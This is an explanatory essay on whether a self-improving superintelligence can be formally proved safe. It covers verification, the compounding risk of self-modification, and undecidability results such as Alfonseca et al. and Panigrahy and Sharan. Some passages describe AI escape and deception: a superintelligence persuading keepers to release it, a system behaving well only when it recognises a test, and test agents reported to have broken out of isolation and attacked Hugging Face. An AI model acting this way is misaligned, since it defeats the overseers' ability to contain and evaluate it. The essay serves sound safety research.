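# Whether a self-contained superintelligence can be built and proved safe

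## What a proof of safety consists of

The aim of provably safe artificial intelligence is to prove mathematically, before an AI system runs, that it will act well. In the most ambitious version, a single machine would surpass human ability, improve its own design and have such a proof from its first day of operation. The Singularity Institute, a small San Francisco non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up that version. The method comes from formal verification, an older field whose techniques chip designers routinely use to show that a circuit meets its specification. Whether the method can be extended from circuits to a superhuman machine depends on what such a proof has to contain.

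### Terms

A superintelligence is a system that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would excel. Bostrom says it could be, for example, a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excludes a company or the scientific community, because neither is a single intellect and both do many things worse than one person does. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* concedes that some words in the definition, such as "practically", are vague.

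A general system is one that can do most kinds of intellectual work people do. It need not be superhuman or proved safe. A system can also be superhuman at one task without being general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

"Self-contained" has two senses that are easily confused in arguments about AI safety. It can mean complete in itself, so that one system holds all of its own competence, goals and means of improvement, and works without people or outside services. An example is the "seed AI" that MIRI describes, a program that keeps improving itself until it is generally intelligent. The word can also mean sealed off from the world, as when engineers run a system with no internet connection and no motors and take only answers from it. A system can have either property without the other. A seed AI could have an internet connection, and a program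 on a disconnected computer might still need engineers to retrain it for every new task. The first sense is the one that matters for the proposal, and a sealed system is better called isolated.

Supporters of the proposal did not expect isolation to replace a proof. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) considered it safer to assume that people cannot forcibly constrain an advanced AI. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could persuade its keepers to release it, and that other laboratories would soon build more such systems than anyone could contain.

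Friendliness is the property of reliably acting for human benefit. Yudkowsky chose the word to cover any behaviour that a human would call friendly, whatever mechanism produces it. His glossary describes an AI that does what people ask so long as nobody else gets hurt, and that causes no involuntary pain or death. He did not offer this as a mathematical definition. In his design, the system's highest goals are hypotheses about what friendliness is, which its programmers can correct, so they do not provide the fixed statement that a proof needs.

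### The four parts of a formal verification

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a machine checks, that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set the procedure out with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ. A verifier takes all three and answers yes or no. In symbols the claim is

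S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

where ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a particular run of the system that ends in a violation. Some tools also attach a certificate to a "yes", so that others can check the reasoning afterwards.

S is a description of the system, such as a computer program or a circuit diagram. The theorem is about that description, so it applies to the physical machine only if the machine matches the description. Φ is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do.

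E describes whatever the system interacts with. For a printer driver, E might be a model of the operating system; for a controller, it is a model of the thing being controlled (*Trustworthy AI*, 2020). Engineers usually make E an over-approximation, which allows everything the real surroundings can do and more. A theorem that holds for E then holds for the real surroundings too, but a very loose model produces too many false alarms to be useful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this part the world model and requires it to cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification. Of the two senses of "self-contained", completeness would put everything that matters about the machine inside S, and isolation would shrink E by leaving less of the world for the machine to affect.

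The fourth part is the proof checker, a small program, often called a kernel, that examines every step of a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Nobody therefore needs to trust the person or program that found the proof. Researchers have proved whole pieces of working software correct in this way. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the operating-system kernel seL4 as an example. The trusted base is everything that must still be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the specification, the model of the surroundings and the assumptions about hardware.

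### A worked example: the thermostat

Consider a thermostat in a heated room.

- **S:** once a minute the thermostat reads the temperature. At 22 °C or above it switches the heater off until the next reading; below 22 °C it switches the heater on.
- **E:** with the heater on, the room warms by at most 1 °C before the next reading. With the heater off, the room does not warm at all.
- **Φ:** a room that starts below 23 °C stays below 23 °C.

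The room has infinitely many possible histories, so observation can't cover them all. The proof instead uses an invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is Tₙ < 23, where Tₙ is the temperature at reading n.

1. At the start, T₀ < 23 by assumption.
2. Suppose Tₙ < 23, and suppose also that Tₙ ≥ 22. The heater goes off, the room does not warm, and so Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Tₙ < 23.
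3. Suppose instead that Tₙ < 22. The heater goes on and adds at most 1 °C, so Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Tₙ + 1 < 23.

One of the last two cases applies at every reading, so the invariant holds at every reading. It also holds between readings, because the room warms by at most 1 °C in any part of the minute.

"Stays below 22.5 °C" would fail as an invariant, because a room at 21.9 °C can reach 22.9 °C a minute later. The over-approximation assumes only that the heater adds at most 1 °C a minute, so the theorem also covers a weak heater that adds only 0.3 °C. The number 23 appears nowhere in the thermostat's program, and somebody has to write the specification as a separate document. Yudkowsky makes a similar observation about a program that heats at 72 degrees and cools at 74, and so holds a room near 73 without containing that number.

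Now suppose that the room has a large window and the afternoon sun adds 0.5 °C a minute. At 22.8 °C the thermostat correctly switches the heater off, and a minute later the room is at 23.3 °C. The proof is still valid, because it showed only that the room stays below 23 °C if the surroundings behave as E describes, and these surroundings do not. No checker could have caught the problem, because the window is not represented in anything the checker examines.

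If the engineer notices that the sun also heats the room, they can add this to E, so that the room may warm by up to 0.5 °C with the heater off. Step 2 then fails, and a verifier would return the move from 22.8 °C to 23.3 °C as a counterexample. Raising the limit to 25 °C or 30 °C does not help, because the room in the corrected model can keep warming every minute. To prove the system safe again, the engineer has to add a cooler, or find a physical limit on how far the sun can heat the room and add that to E.

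The engineer can prove an easier, more limited claim without any model of the room, namely that the heater is off whenever the latest reading was 22 °C or above. This holds even in full sun. For AI systems whose designers only partly know the environment, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* likewise suggests proving that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The heater proof is sound, but it covers only the switch, not the temperature that the people in the room care about.

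### How a proof differs from other evidence

A test runs the system on chosen cases and looks at what happens. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that trying every input does prove a function correct when it has finitely many. If the thermostat's sensor reports tenths of a degree from 0 to 40 °C, a technician could try all 401 possible readings and settle how the switch behaves, though not how warm the room gets. For AI systems with practically unlimited inputs, testing falls well short of settling even how the system behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was evaluated for months, and that users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

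A statistical bound goes further than a list of passed tests because it puts a number on the chance of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure (1/e, if failures are independent). At the usual 95% confidence, the test supports only a rate below about three failures per million miles.

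The bound also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, the miles already recorded no longer represent current traffic. An AI system that could recognise test conditions, and behaved well only under them, would make this kind of evidence worthless. Engineers can tighten a bound by reasoning about components. If two redundant sensors each fail at most once in a thousand uses, both fail together at most once in a million, but this assumes that their failures are independent.

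A proof can have a probability as its conclusion, for example that the chance of harm is below some figure, given a probabilistic model of the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts safety as guaranteed whether a system is certain to meet its specification or meets it with a guaranteed probability. The probability in the car example comes from observed miles, whereas a proved probability is deduced from the model and depends on the model being right.

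A safety case is broader than any of these. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. One common layout, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies to AI, divides the document into claims, arguments and evidence. For the thermostat, the claim might be that a nursery will not overheat. The evidence could include the proof above, calibration records for the sensor, and a note that the window has a blind. The proof supports one step of the argument, and the note about the blind supports the assumption the proof depends on.

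A safety case, unlike a proof, can't be checked mechanically. People have to judge whether it is convincing, and a badly made one can become a bureaucratic formality. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI rely mostly on tests of a finished model, whereas an aircraft is made safe by engineering decisions throughout its development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

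### The feasibility claim as six premises

The claim that people can build a self-contained superintelligence and prove it safe before it runs needs all of the following to be true.

1. **People can specify friendliness.** The thermostat's specification was a single inequality. Friendliness needs an equally exact statement that still captures what people mean by it.
2. **Logic permits the proof.** Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can settle certain questions about programs, and those results must leave room for this one.
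3. **The proof survives self-modification.** The thermostat's program never changes. A self-improving system rewrites S, and a theorem about the old S does not automatically apply to the new one.
4. **People can model the world.** A superintelligence would act in surroundings with a great many sunny windows, some of them of its own making.
5. **Engineers can verify a system of the size needed.** The thermostat's proof had two cases to consider.
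6. **The checker deserves trust.** A checker with a flaw might accept a false proof.

The claim fails if any one of its premises is false, so supporting five of them does not establish it. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Theorems bear directly on what logic permits and on self-modification. The size of system that engineers can verify depends on tools and labour, so the answer can change from year to year. Specifying friendliness requires the mathematics to match human intentions, and modelling the world requires it to match physical reality. No proof within the mathematics can show that either match is good.

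A proof about a design may not hold for the machine that engineers build from it. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a joint critique of the Singularity Institute's programme, Sotala argued that the friendliness proof might be wrong, and that even if the theory were perfect, practical compromises would leave the finished system unproved.

Weaker claims take less to prove. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system, and a guarantee for one module can be proved without defining friendliness. Such a guarantee may be well worth having, but it does not show that the whole system is safe.

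A false premise in the list above would not stop anyone from building a general system without a proof, just as people used thermostats long before anyone proved theorems about them. Sotala expected developers with no friendliness requirement to reach general AI before those who waited for a proof, and concluded that imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems deserved work in the meantime.

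## Why a proof was sought for a self-improving system

Researchers sought a proof because the seed AI could rewrite itself faster than anyone could check the changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, set out the problem in 2001, when his main defence was a machine that could recover from mistakes. Over the next dozen years he and others came to want proofs, because even a tiny risk becomes a large one if a machine takes it often enough.

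### From recovering errors to proving each step

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a forecaster's caution from an engineer's. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious engineer of a friendly AI assumes that the machine will go from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will redesign itself without human help, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical errors. On these assumptions, the first version has to reach superhuman ability without a single error it can't recover from. Yudkowsky assumed a very fast takeoff partly out of caution, but he also thought it was the most likely outcome.

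Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain, so the design had to tolerate it. He hoped to make goals as resilient as a sorting routine in a machine that aims to become more capable. If someone replaces a fast routine with a slow one, such a machine will eventually notice and restore the fast one, even if it has lost all memory of it. Likewise, a machine that aimed to be friendly would treat its code as evidence of what the programmers had meant, and would correct their mistakes. Its friendliness should survive radiation that flips bits in memory, half-finished updates and ordinary bugs. This works only if the machine's core goals already include being friendly, because otherwise it has no reason to repair its friendliness.

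Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, then a research associate of the Singularity Institute, set a "grand challenge" in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They wanted a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement with no human involvement. They ruled out fixed restrictions on behaviour because a machine smarter than its designers could probably get round them. Ideally, they wrote, every generation would prove that it and any upgrade were safe, and outsiders could examine the proof.

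They did not think anyone knew how to do this. The obstacles they listed included the tendency of design errors to increase with complexity and Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. But they also pointed out that a machine with goals has a reason to protect them. They quoted an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. If that is right, a friendly machine would not choose to become unfriendly, and the remaining danger is that it changes its goals by accident.

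### The compounding argument

In early 2013, Yudkowsky replied to Fox and Sotala's critique of the Institute's plan with the sharpest version of the argument, which has four premises.

1. A self-improving AI modifies itself a very large number of times, N. Yudkowsky's figure is a billion.
2. Each modification has some chance, p, of corrupting the machine's goals.
3. That chance is still there at the next modification, however many earlier ones went well.
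4. Corrupted goals stay corrupted.

The goals survive only if every modification leaves them intact, so the chances of success multiply:

P(goals survive) = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

The table gives the result for a thousand modifications, about the scale that Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind, and for a billion.

| Risk per modification (p) | Survival after 1,000 | Survival after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
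| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | above 99.9999% | 99% |

Yudkowsky wrote that the separate probabilities "sum to ~1". Their sum, pN, is only an upper limit on the chance of failure. When p is one in 100 million, pN is 10, which is too large to be a probability, but the exact formula still gives a 99.995% chance of failure.

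Testing could not show that the risk was as low as one in 100 billion. By the same calculation as for the self-driving car, engineers would need about 300 billion trial modifications without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the changes that a far more capable machine makes later, and nobody can arrange that in advance. This is why Yudkowsky had little patience with "heuristic" safety, meaning safeguards judged fairly likely to work. He thought that a designer content with a 40% chance of success would never study the problem closely enough to discover that the real chance was near zero.

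### Why a computer chip looked promising

Yudkowsky thought a system could modify itself repeatedly without each modification adding a fresh risk, because self-modification begins inside a computer chip, which he called "highly deterministic". The same program with the same input gives the same result every time. A new version's behavior therefore follows mathematically from its code, and a machine could in principle prove that the new version keeps the same goals before switching to it.

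Such a proof would work like the thermostat's invariant, which covers the billionth reading as well as the tenth. Suppose each version of an AI accepts a successor only if a checked proof shows that the successor keeps both the goals and this acceptance rule. If such proofs are logically possible, every version keeps the goals. The remaining doubt is about the trusted base, which all the steps share. If there is a 1% chance that some part of it is wrong, the goals have a 99% chance of surviving, whether the AI is modified ten times or a billion.

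Chips make random errors. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that a hardware fault or a short circuit could alter a system after its designers have finished it. One commenter on the critique by Fox and Sotala thought it foolish to run even a proved system on commodity hardware. These faults compound, but engineers can suppress them because they are random. For example, three computers can carry out each step and use the majority result. If each one errs independently once in a billion steps, the probability that two err on the same step is about 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or three in a billion billion. Over a billion steps, the risk of such a double error is about three in a billion.

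Redundancy does not help against a mistake in the design, because all three computers contain the mistake and give the same wrong answer. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like a proof to guard against design mistakes.

### Are the failures independent?

Another commenter objected that flawed modifications "cannot be logically independent", since a design either contains a flaw that keeps interfering with modifications or does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a design has a flaw which corrupts the goals once in a million modifications, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. Then the first modification has a one in ten million chance of going wrong. With that value for p, the formula gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ that the goals survive a billion modifications, which is effectively zero. The right answer is 90%, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the flaw exists.

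A small risk at each step therefore dooms an unproved design only if the risk persists after a long run of successes, as the third premise requires. A team that happens to have the flawed design is still in danger, and early success would not reveal a rare flaw. A flaw that causes failure half the time has only a one in 1,024 chance of staying hidden through ten modifications, but one that causes failure once in a million times would almost certainly stay hidden.

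The same commenter suggested that the risk could also shrink, because a growing machine might use its extra computing power to make ever safer modifications. If the first modification carries a risk of 0.5% and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 1%. But the machine might instead accept a constant risk of one in ten billion per modification, to save effort. The chance of failure would then be about 10% over a billion modifications, and failure would be almost certain over a hundred billion.

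A lasting guarantee could come from probability instead of logic. Suppose someone could score the soundness of a machine's goals as a number X between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the goals are lost for good, and that each modification, on average, leaves X no lower than before. The average value of X then never falls below its starting value. Since X is never more than 1, the chance that it is above zero is at least as large as its average. A machine that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of never losing its goals, however often it modifies itself. But nobody has shown how to calculate X for a real system, or how to ensure that its average does not fall when the system enters unfamiliar conditions.

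### Can anything correct an error between steps?

If a check catches and reverses a fraction r of corruptions before the next modification, the effective risk falls from p to p(1 − r). A check that catches 999 in 1,000 would cut a risk of one in 100 million to one in 100 billion, and the chance of surviving a billion modifications would rise from 0.005% to 99%. One commenter argued more generally that the fourth or tenth generation might solve a problem the designers left unsolved, so nobody should assume that a bug lasts for a billion rounds.

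According to the replies, whether a machine would find a bug in itself depends on which part contains the bug. If the bug affects how the machine decides what counts as a bug, the machine has no reason to find it. A machine might also work out exactly what its designers intended and still have no motive to do it, since its intended purpose would be just another fact, like the mass of the Moon.

The analogy with sorting is weak here because a clock can be used to identify a slow routine regardless of the machine's goals, whereas a machine with corrupted goals would judge those goals by the corrupted standard and approve them. Yudkowsky's early design addresses errors outside the core of the goal system, but not an error in the core itself.

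People or separate equipment could do the checking instead. Yudkowsky accepted such tripwires as a fallback that could reveal a failed approach in time to abandon it, but he did not trust them as a basis for repairing a machine and letting it continue. He also pointed out that a tripwire in the machine's own code has to survive when the machine rewrites that code, so it must be as stable as the goals it protects.

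### Does improvement take a billion unsupervised rewrites?

Yudkowsky did not derive the figure of a billion, and the argument is much weaker without it. If each modification carries a risk of one in 100,000, a thousand modifications leave a 99% chance of success. The number of modifications also affects whether people can help by reviewing them. A billion in a week would be about 1,650 every second, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 1,900 years. A thousand at one a day would take less than three years and allow a full day to review each.

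It is unclear what counts as a self-modification, and one participant in the discussion asked whether there is any clean border between self-modification and learning. A system could easily reach a billion changes if each new belief counts, but most of those changes would never affect its goals. The total could be small if only redesigns count.

Another participant proposed a machine that cannot rewrite itself. It would report its bugs to engineers and improve only by adding to a database of reasoning methods. Others answered that a capable machine could write a new program and run that instead, or simulate the program if it could not run it directly. Someone suggested putting the goals in read-only memory. The machine could then imagine acting on other goals, but it would judge the results by the original ones. This protects the machine's own goals but not those of a successor it builds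 elsewhere.

The case for needing a proof is therefore strongest for the machine Yudkowsky expected, one that redesigns itself very quickly, with nobody able to intervene. Fox and Sotala agreed that such a machine would need a proof, but they doubted that such rapid self-improvement would follow soon after the first general system. They thought a slower takeoff might leave time for other safety work.

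### The built system is not the proved design

Their other objection, that practical shortcuts would leave the finished system unproved, applies even if the takeoff is fast. It rests on a comparison with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI is exact enough to prove theorems about, but a working program can only approximate it, and by 2013 only toy versions existed. Fox and Sotala expected that the Singularity Institute's theory would also have to be approximated in practice.

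One reader replied that programmers can verify the program itself, with proof software such as Coq. This is difficult and expensive for large programs, but the reader cited a research project that had reproduced much of an ordinary desktop system in about 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 200 million in commercial versions. If AI software contains as much avoidable complexity, its essential part might be small enough to verify. Fox answered that programmers already know from long experience what a desktop system has to do. Nobody had yet built a general AI, and he doubted that anyone could start with a compact version. He expected a real one to need a jumble of modules for attention, vision, memory and managing subgoals.

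The reply answers part of the objection. A theorem about the actual code covers every shortcut in it, so departures from the original theory no longer matter. But the proof then has to deal with those shortcuts, which no clean theory describes. Such a proof also doesn't solve any problems with the specification or the model of the world.

Fox and Sotala worried that the proof itself might be wrong. A cryptography researcher in the same discussion supported this concern, recalling a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. A machine-checked proof guards against such errors.

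Yudkowsky replied that he had never sought perfect safety, which he called "imaginary". His method could still fail, but he claimed that a design with a fresh chance of failure at every step is certain to fail eventually, so removing those repeated risks is the least a design must do. This is a fair answer to the charge of perfectionism, and he and his colleague Nate Soares later wrote that no literal proof is needed. His reply does not address the point about implementation, because shortcuts in the finished machine could bring back the repeated risks that the theory had removed. Fox and Sotala concluded that even a theoretically friendly design would need the ordinary safeguards too.

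The Institute, by then renamed MIRI, then studied the logic of the problem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft by Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, which had been refined at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. They modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. MIRI later gave up its plan to build a friendly AI itself. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the main reason was new evidence of how hard the technical problem is.

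## What computability theory rules out

Alan Turing's 1936 theorem and later results that build on it rule out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. Critics sometimes argue that the theorem also prevents anyone from proving a superintelligence safe, whatever its design, which would refute the feasibility claim's second premise, that logic permits the proof. But the proposal requires a proof about only one program, which its designers are free to choose.

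### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, while others run forever, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches zero. The halting problem is to write a single program that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether that program will stop. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

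Turing proved that no such program exists. Suppose somebody has written one, called HALTS. A programmer could use it to write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program P and works as follows:

1. It uses HALTS to predict whether P stops when P receives its own text as input.
2. If the prediction is "stops", CONTRARY loops forever. If the prediction is "runs forever", CONTRARY stops.

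When CONTRARY receives its own text as input, it loops forever if HALTS predicts that it will stop, and it stops if HALTS predicts that it will loop forever. HALTS is wrong in both cases. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program will stop "undecidable", meaning that no program answers every case of it correctly in a finite time.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the number 7. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so an algorithm can still check whether a program is under 1,000 lines long.

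Rice's proof turns a checker for such a property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a program G has the property and a program that never outputs anything lacks it. (If the program with no output has the property, we choose a G that lacks it.) To find out whether a program P stops on some input, we write a new program that first runs P on that input and then behaves like G. If P stops, the new program has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks the property. A checker that was right about every program would therefore reveal whether P stops.

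One harmful run shows that a program is unsafe, but no single run shows that it is safe, as Dijkstra observed of bugs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses logicians' notation for this difference, in which Π₁ marks a statement about all cases and Σ₁ a statement that some case exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

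Turing's theorem still applies however clever the checker is. Kang and Kim consider an AI model that proposes likely attacks or proofs, and a checker that tests each one. The model can put the best candidates first, but if it gives up after a set number of attempts, it will still miss an existing answer in infinitely many cases. A better model does find more of the existing proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts from one of its models, many with proofs written for a proof checker. A safety proof for a particular design would also be a finite object that such a search could find.

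### The proof that no program can detect all harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They made generous assumptions, including that engineers had a precise and perfectly reliable way to express what counts as harming people. They asked whether a program, Harm(R, D), could determine if running a program R on an input D would harm anyone. A controller could use Harm to block R whenever running it would cause harm.

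Their proof has five steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I with no effect on the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out a routine that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. If Harm were right about every program and input, applying it to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops on I, for every T and I.
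5. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no such Harm exists.

The proof is about arbitrary programs, so applying it to superintelligence requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that its language contains an instruction that harms people. They conclude that containment is "incomputable" and that the best possible checker would still have a small but positive error rate.

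If T is a program that stops at once, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. That one example shows that HaltHarm is unsafe, so no one would want to prove it safe. But no single algorithm can determine, for every possible input, whether HaltHarm will cause harm.

### The reply: designers choose the program

In February 2021 the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It traces the core of that paper's argument to Rice's theorem but objects to the conclusion, because people can still prove things about particular programs even if no procedure can predict every program. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers routinely reason about particular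 programs and have even verified operating systems.

Turing and Rice showed that no single checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe, but their results do not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Undecidability never applies to a single program, because the correct answer is either "safe" or "unsafe". A trivial program that always prints the correct answer therefore exists, although knowing which answer is correct takes a proof.

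Some individual programs are hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Opening the safe stands for any forbidden act. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture as of November 2026. A designer who wants a proof of safety can avoid building a machine whose safety depends on the conjecture.

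The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues therefore does not rule out a superintelligence with a safety proof. It also does not rule out checkers that handle only some programs, checkers that sometimes return "don't know", or a monitor that blocks a forbidden instruction when a program reaches it instead of predicting it beforehand. None of this means that such a proof exists. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

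### Must a superintelligence run arbitrary programs?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. The superintelligence they have in mind would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input and be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation.

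The point about language is weak because an engineer could write the thermostat's program in Python, which is Turing-complete, and the proof would still have two cases. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program step by step, but people have reasons for what they choose to compute.

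It may be unrealistic to expect a general system never to run arbitrary programs, because people use AI systems to write and run software, and nobody can list in advance the programs they will ask for. But a system that runs arbitrary programs can still be proved safe if the proved property does not depend on what those programs do.

For example, suppose an arbitrary program recommends "on" or "off" to the thermostat each minute, and the thermostat treats no answer within one second as "off". The thermostat follows the recommendation below 22 °C and switches the heater off regardless at 22 °C or above. No general method can predict the recommendations, but one can still prove that the room stays below 23 °C if its surroundings behave as modelled, because the proof covers both possible answers.

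*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI models. A judge program examines each output and replaces an unacceptable one with an output already known to pass. Every final output then satisfies the judge, whatever the model computes. This requires the model to finish, so the paper recommends that engineers guarantee it always stops. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of calculations, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not, so it needs a limit on its steps. More generally, the paper recommends building AI systems from individually proved parts and operations, which can yield infinitely many proved systems.

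The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is writing the judge. The thermostat's judge only compares a temperature reading with 22. A superintelligence would act on plans that its programs produced, so its judge would have to recognise friendliness in those plans. A judge that sees only one output at a time could also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

### A system that never makes a false claim

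In September 2025 Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. The theorem depends on their definitions:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a particular problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

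The simplest version of the proof assumes a deterministic system A that always gives an answer. It uses a program that asks A whether the program itself always stops. The program loops forever if A answers "yes" and stops at once otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot answer "yes", because doing so would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines. Since A cannot give the correct answer, "yes", it fails a problem that a human can solve, so by definition it is not an AGI.

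A cannot use the human's argument, because the program would loop if A answered "yes". The human avoids this problem only because the program calls A and not the human. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general. Retraining A to handle this program does not help, because someone can write a new program around the retrained system.

The result also holds for systems that state probabilities. Even if a system's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones, the system must abstain on at least one program that stops with at least 99% probability.

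These definitions fall far short of friendliness. A system that always answered "don't know" would count as safe, as would one that truthfully announced it was about to poison a reservoir. The definition of AGI is stricter than the usual definition of superintelligence. It requires a system to solve every problem that a human can provably solve, whereas Bostrom's requires it to outperform humans in "practically every" field. A machine that outperformed people at everything except puzzles written around its own code would still meet Bostrom's definition.

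The theorem therefore doesn't block a safety proof for a well-chosen design. It assumes that the system is safe and that people accept it as safe, as they would after a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst case, but suggest that programs that call the system itself may not be far-fetched once systems have general abilities.

### Systems that keep changing

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) covers both fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves. For fixed systems, it argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time.

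The paper accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite machine is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. It answers Melo and colleagues by considering all finite machines together. In 1950, the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. This also does not prevent a proof of one particular statement, such as the thermostat's proof, which covers infinitely many rooms in a few lines.

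For self-modifying systems, the paper introduces a rule, Φ, that turns each version of a program into the next. It considers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and leave a do-nothing program without the desired property. For any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification would change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps the same status". The paper concludes that permanent certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which it equates with narrow AI.

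This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem covers all programs, including unsafe ones, while the conclusion is about programs already known to be safe. In the paper's own example, the desired property is that a program answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every program that has the property loses it, so for these programs an algorithm that always prints "lost" is always right. Under some other modification rules, whether a program keeps the property is undecidable even for programs known to be safe. For example, the next version might answer only if an arbitrary program named by the current version stops.

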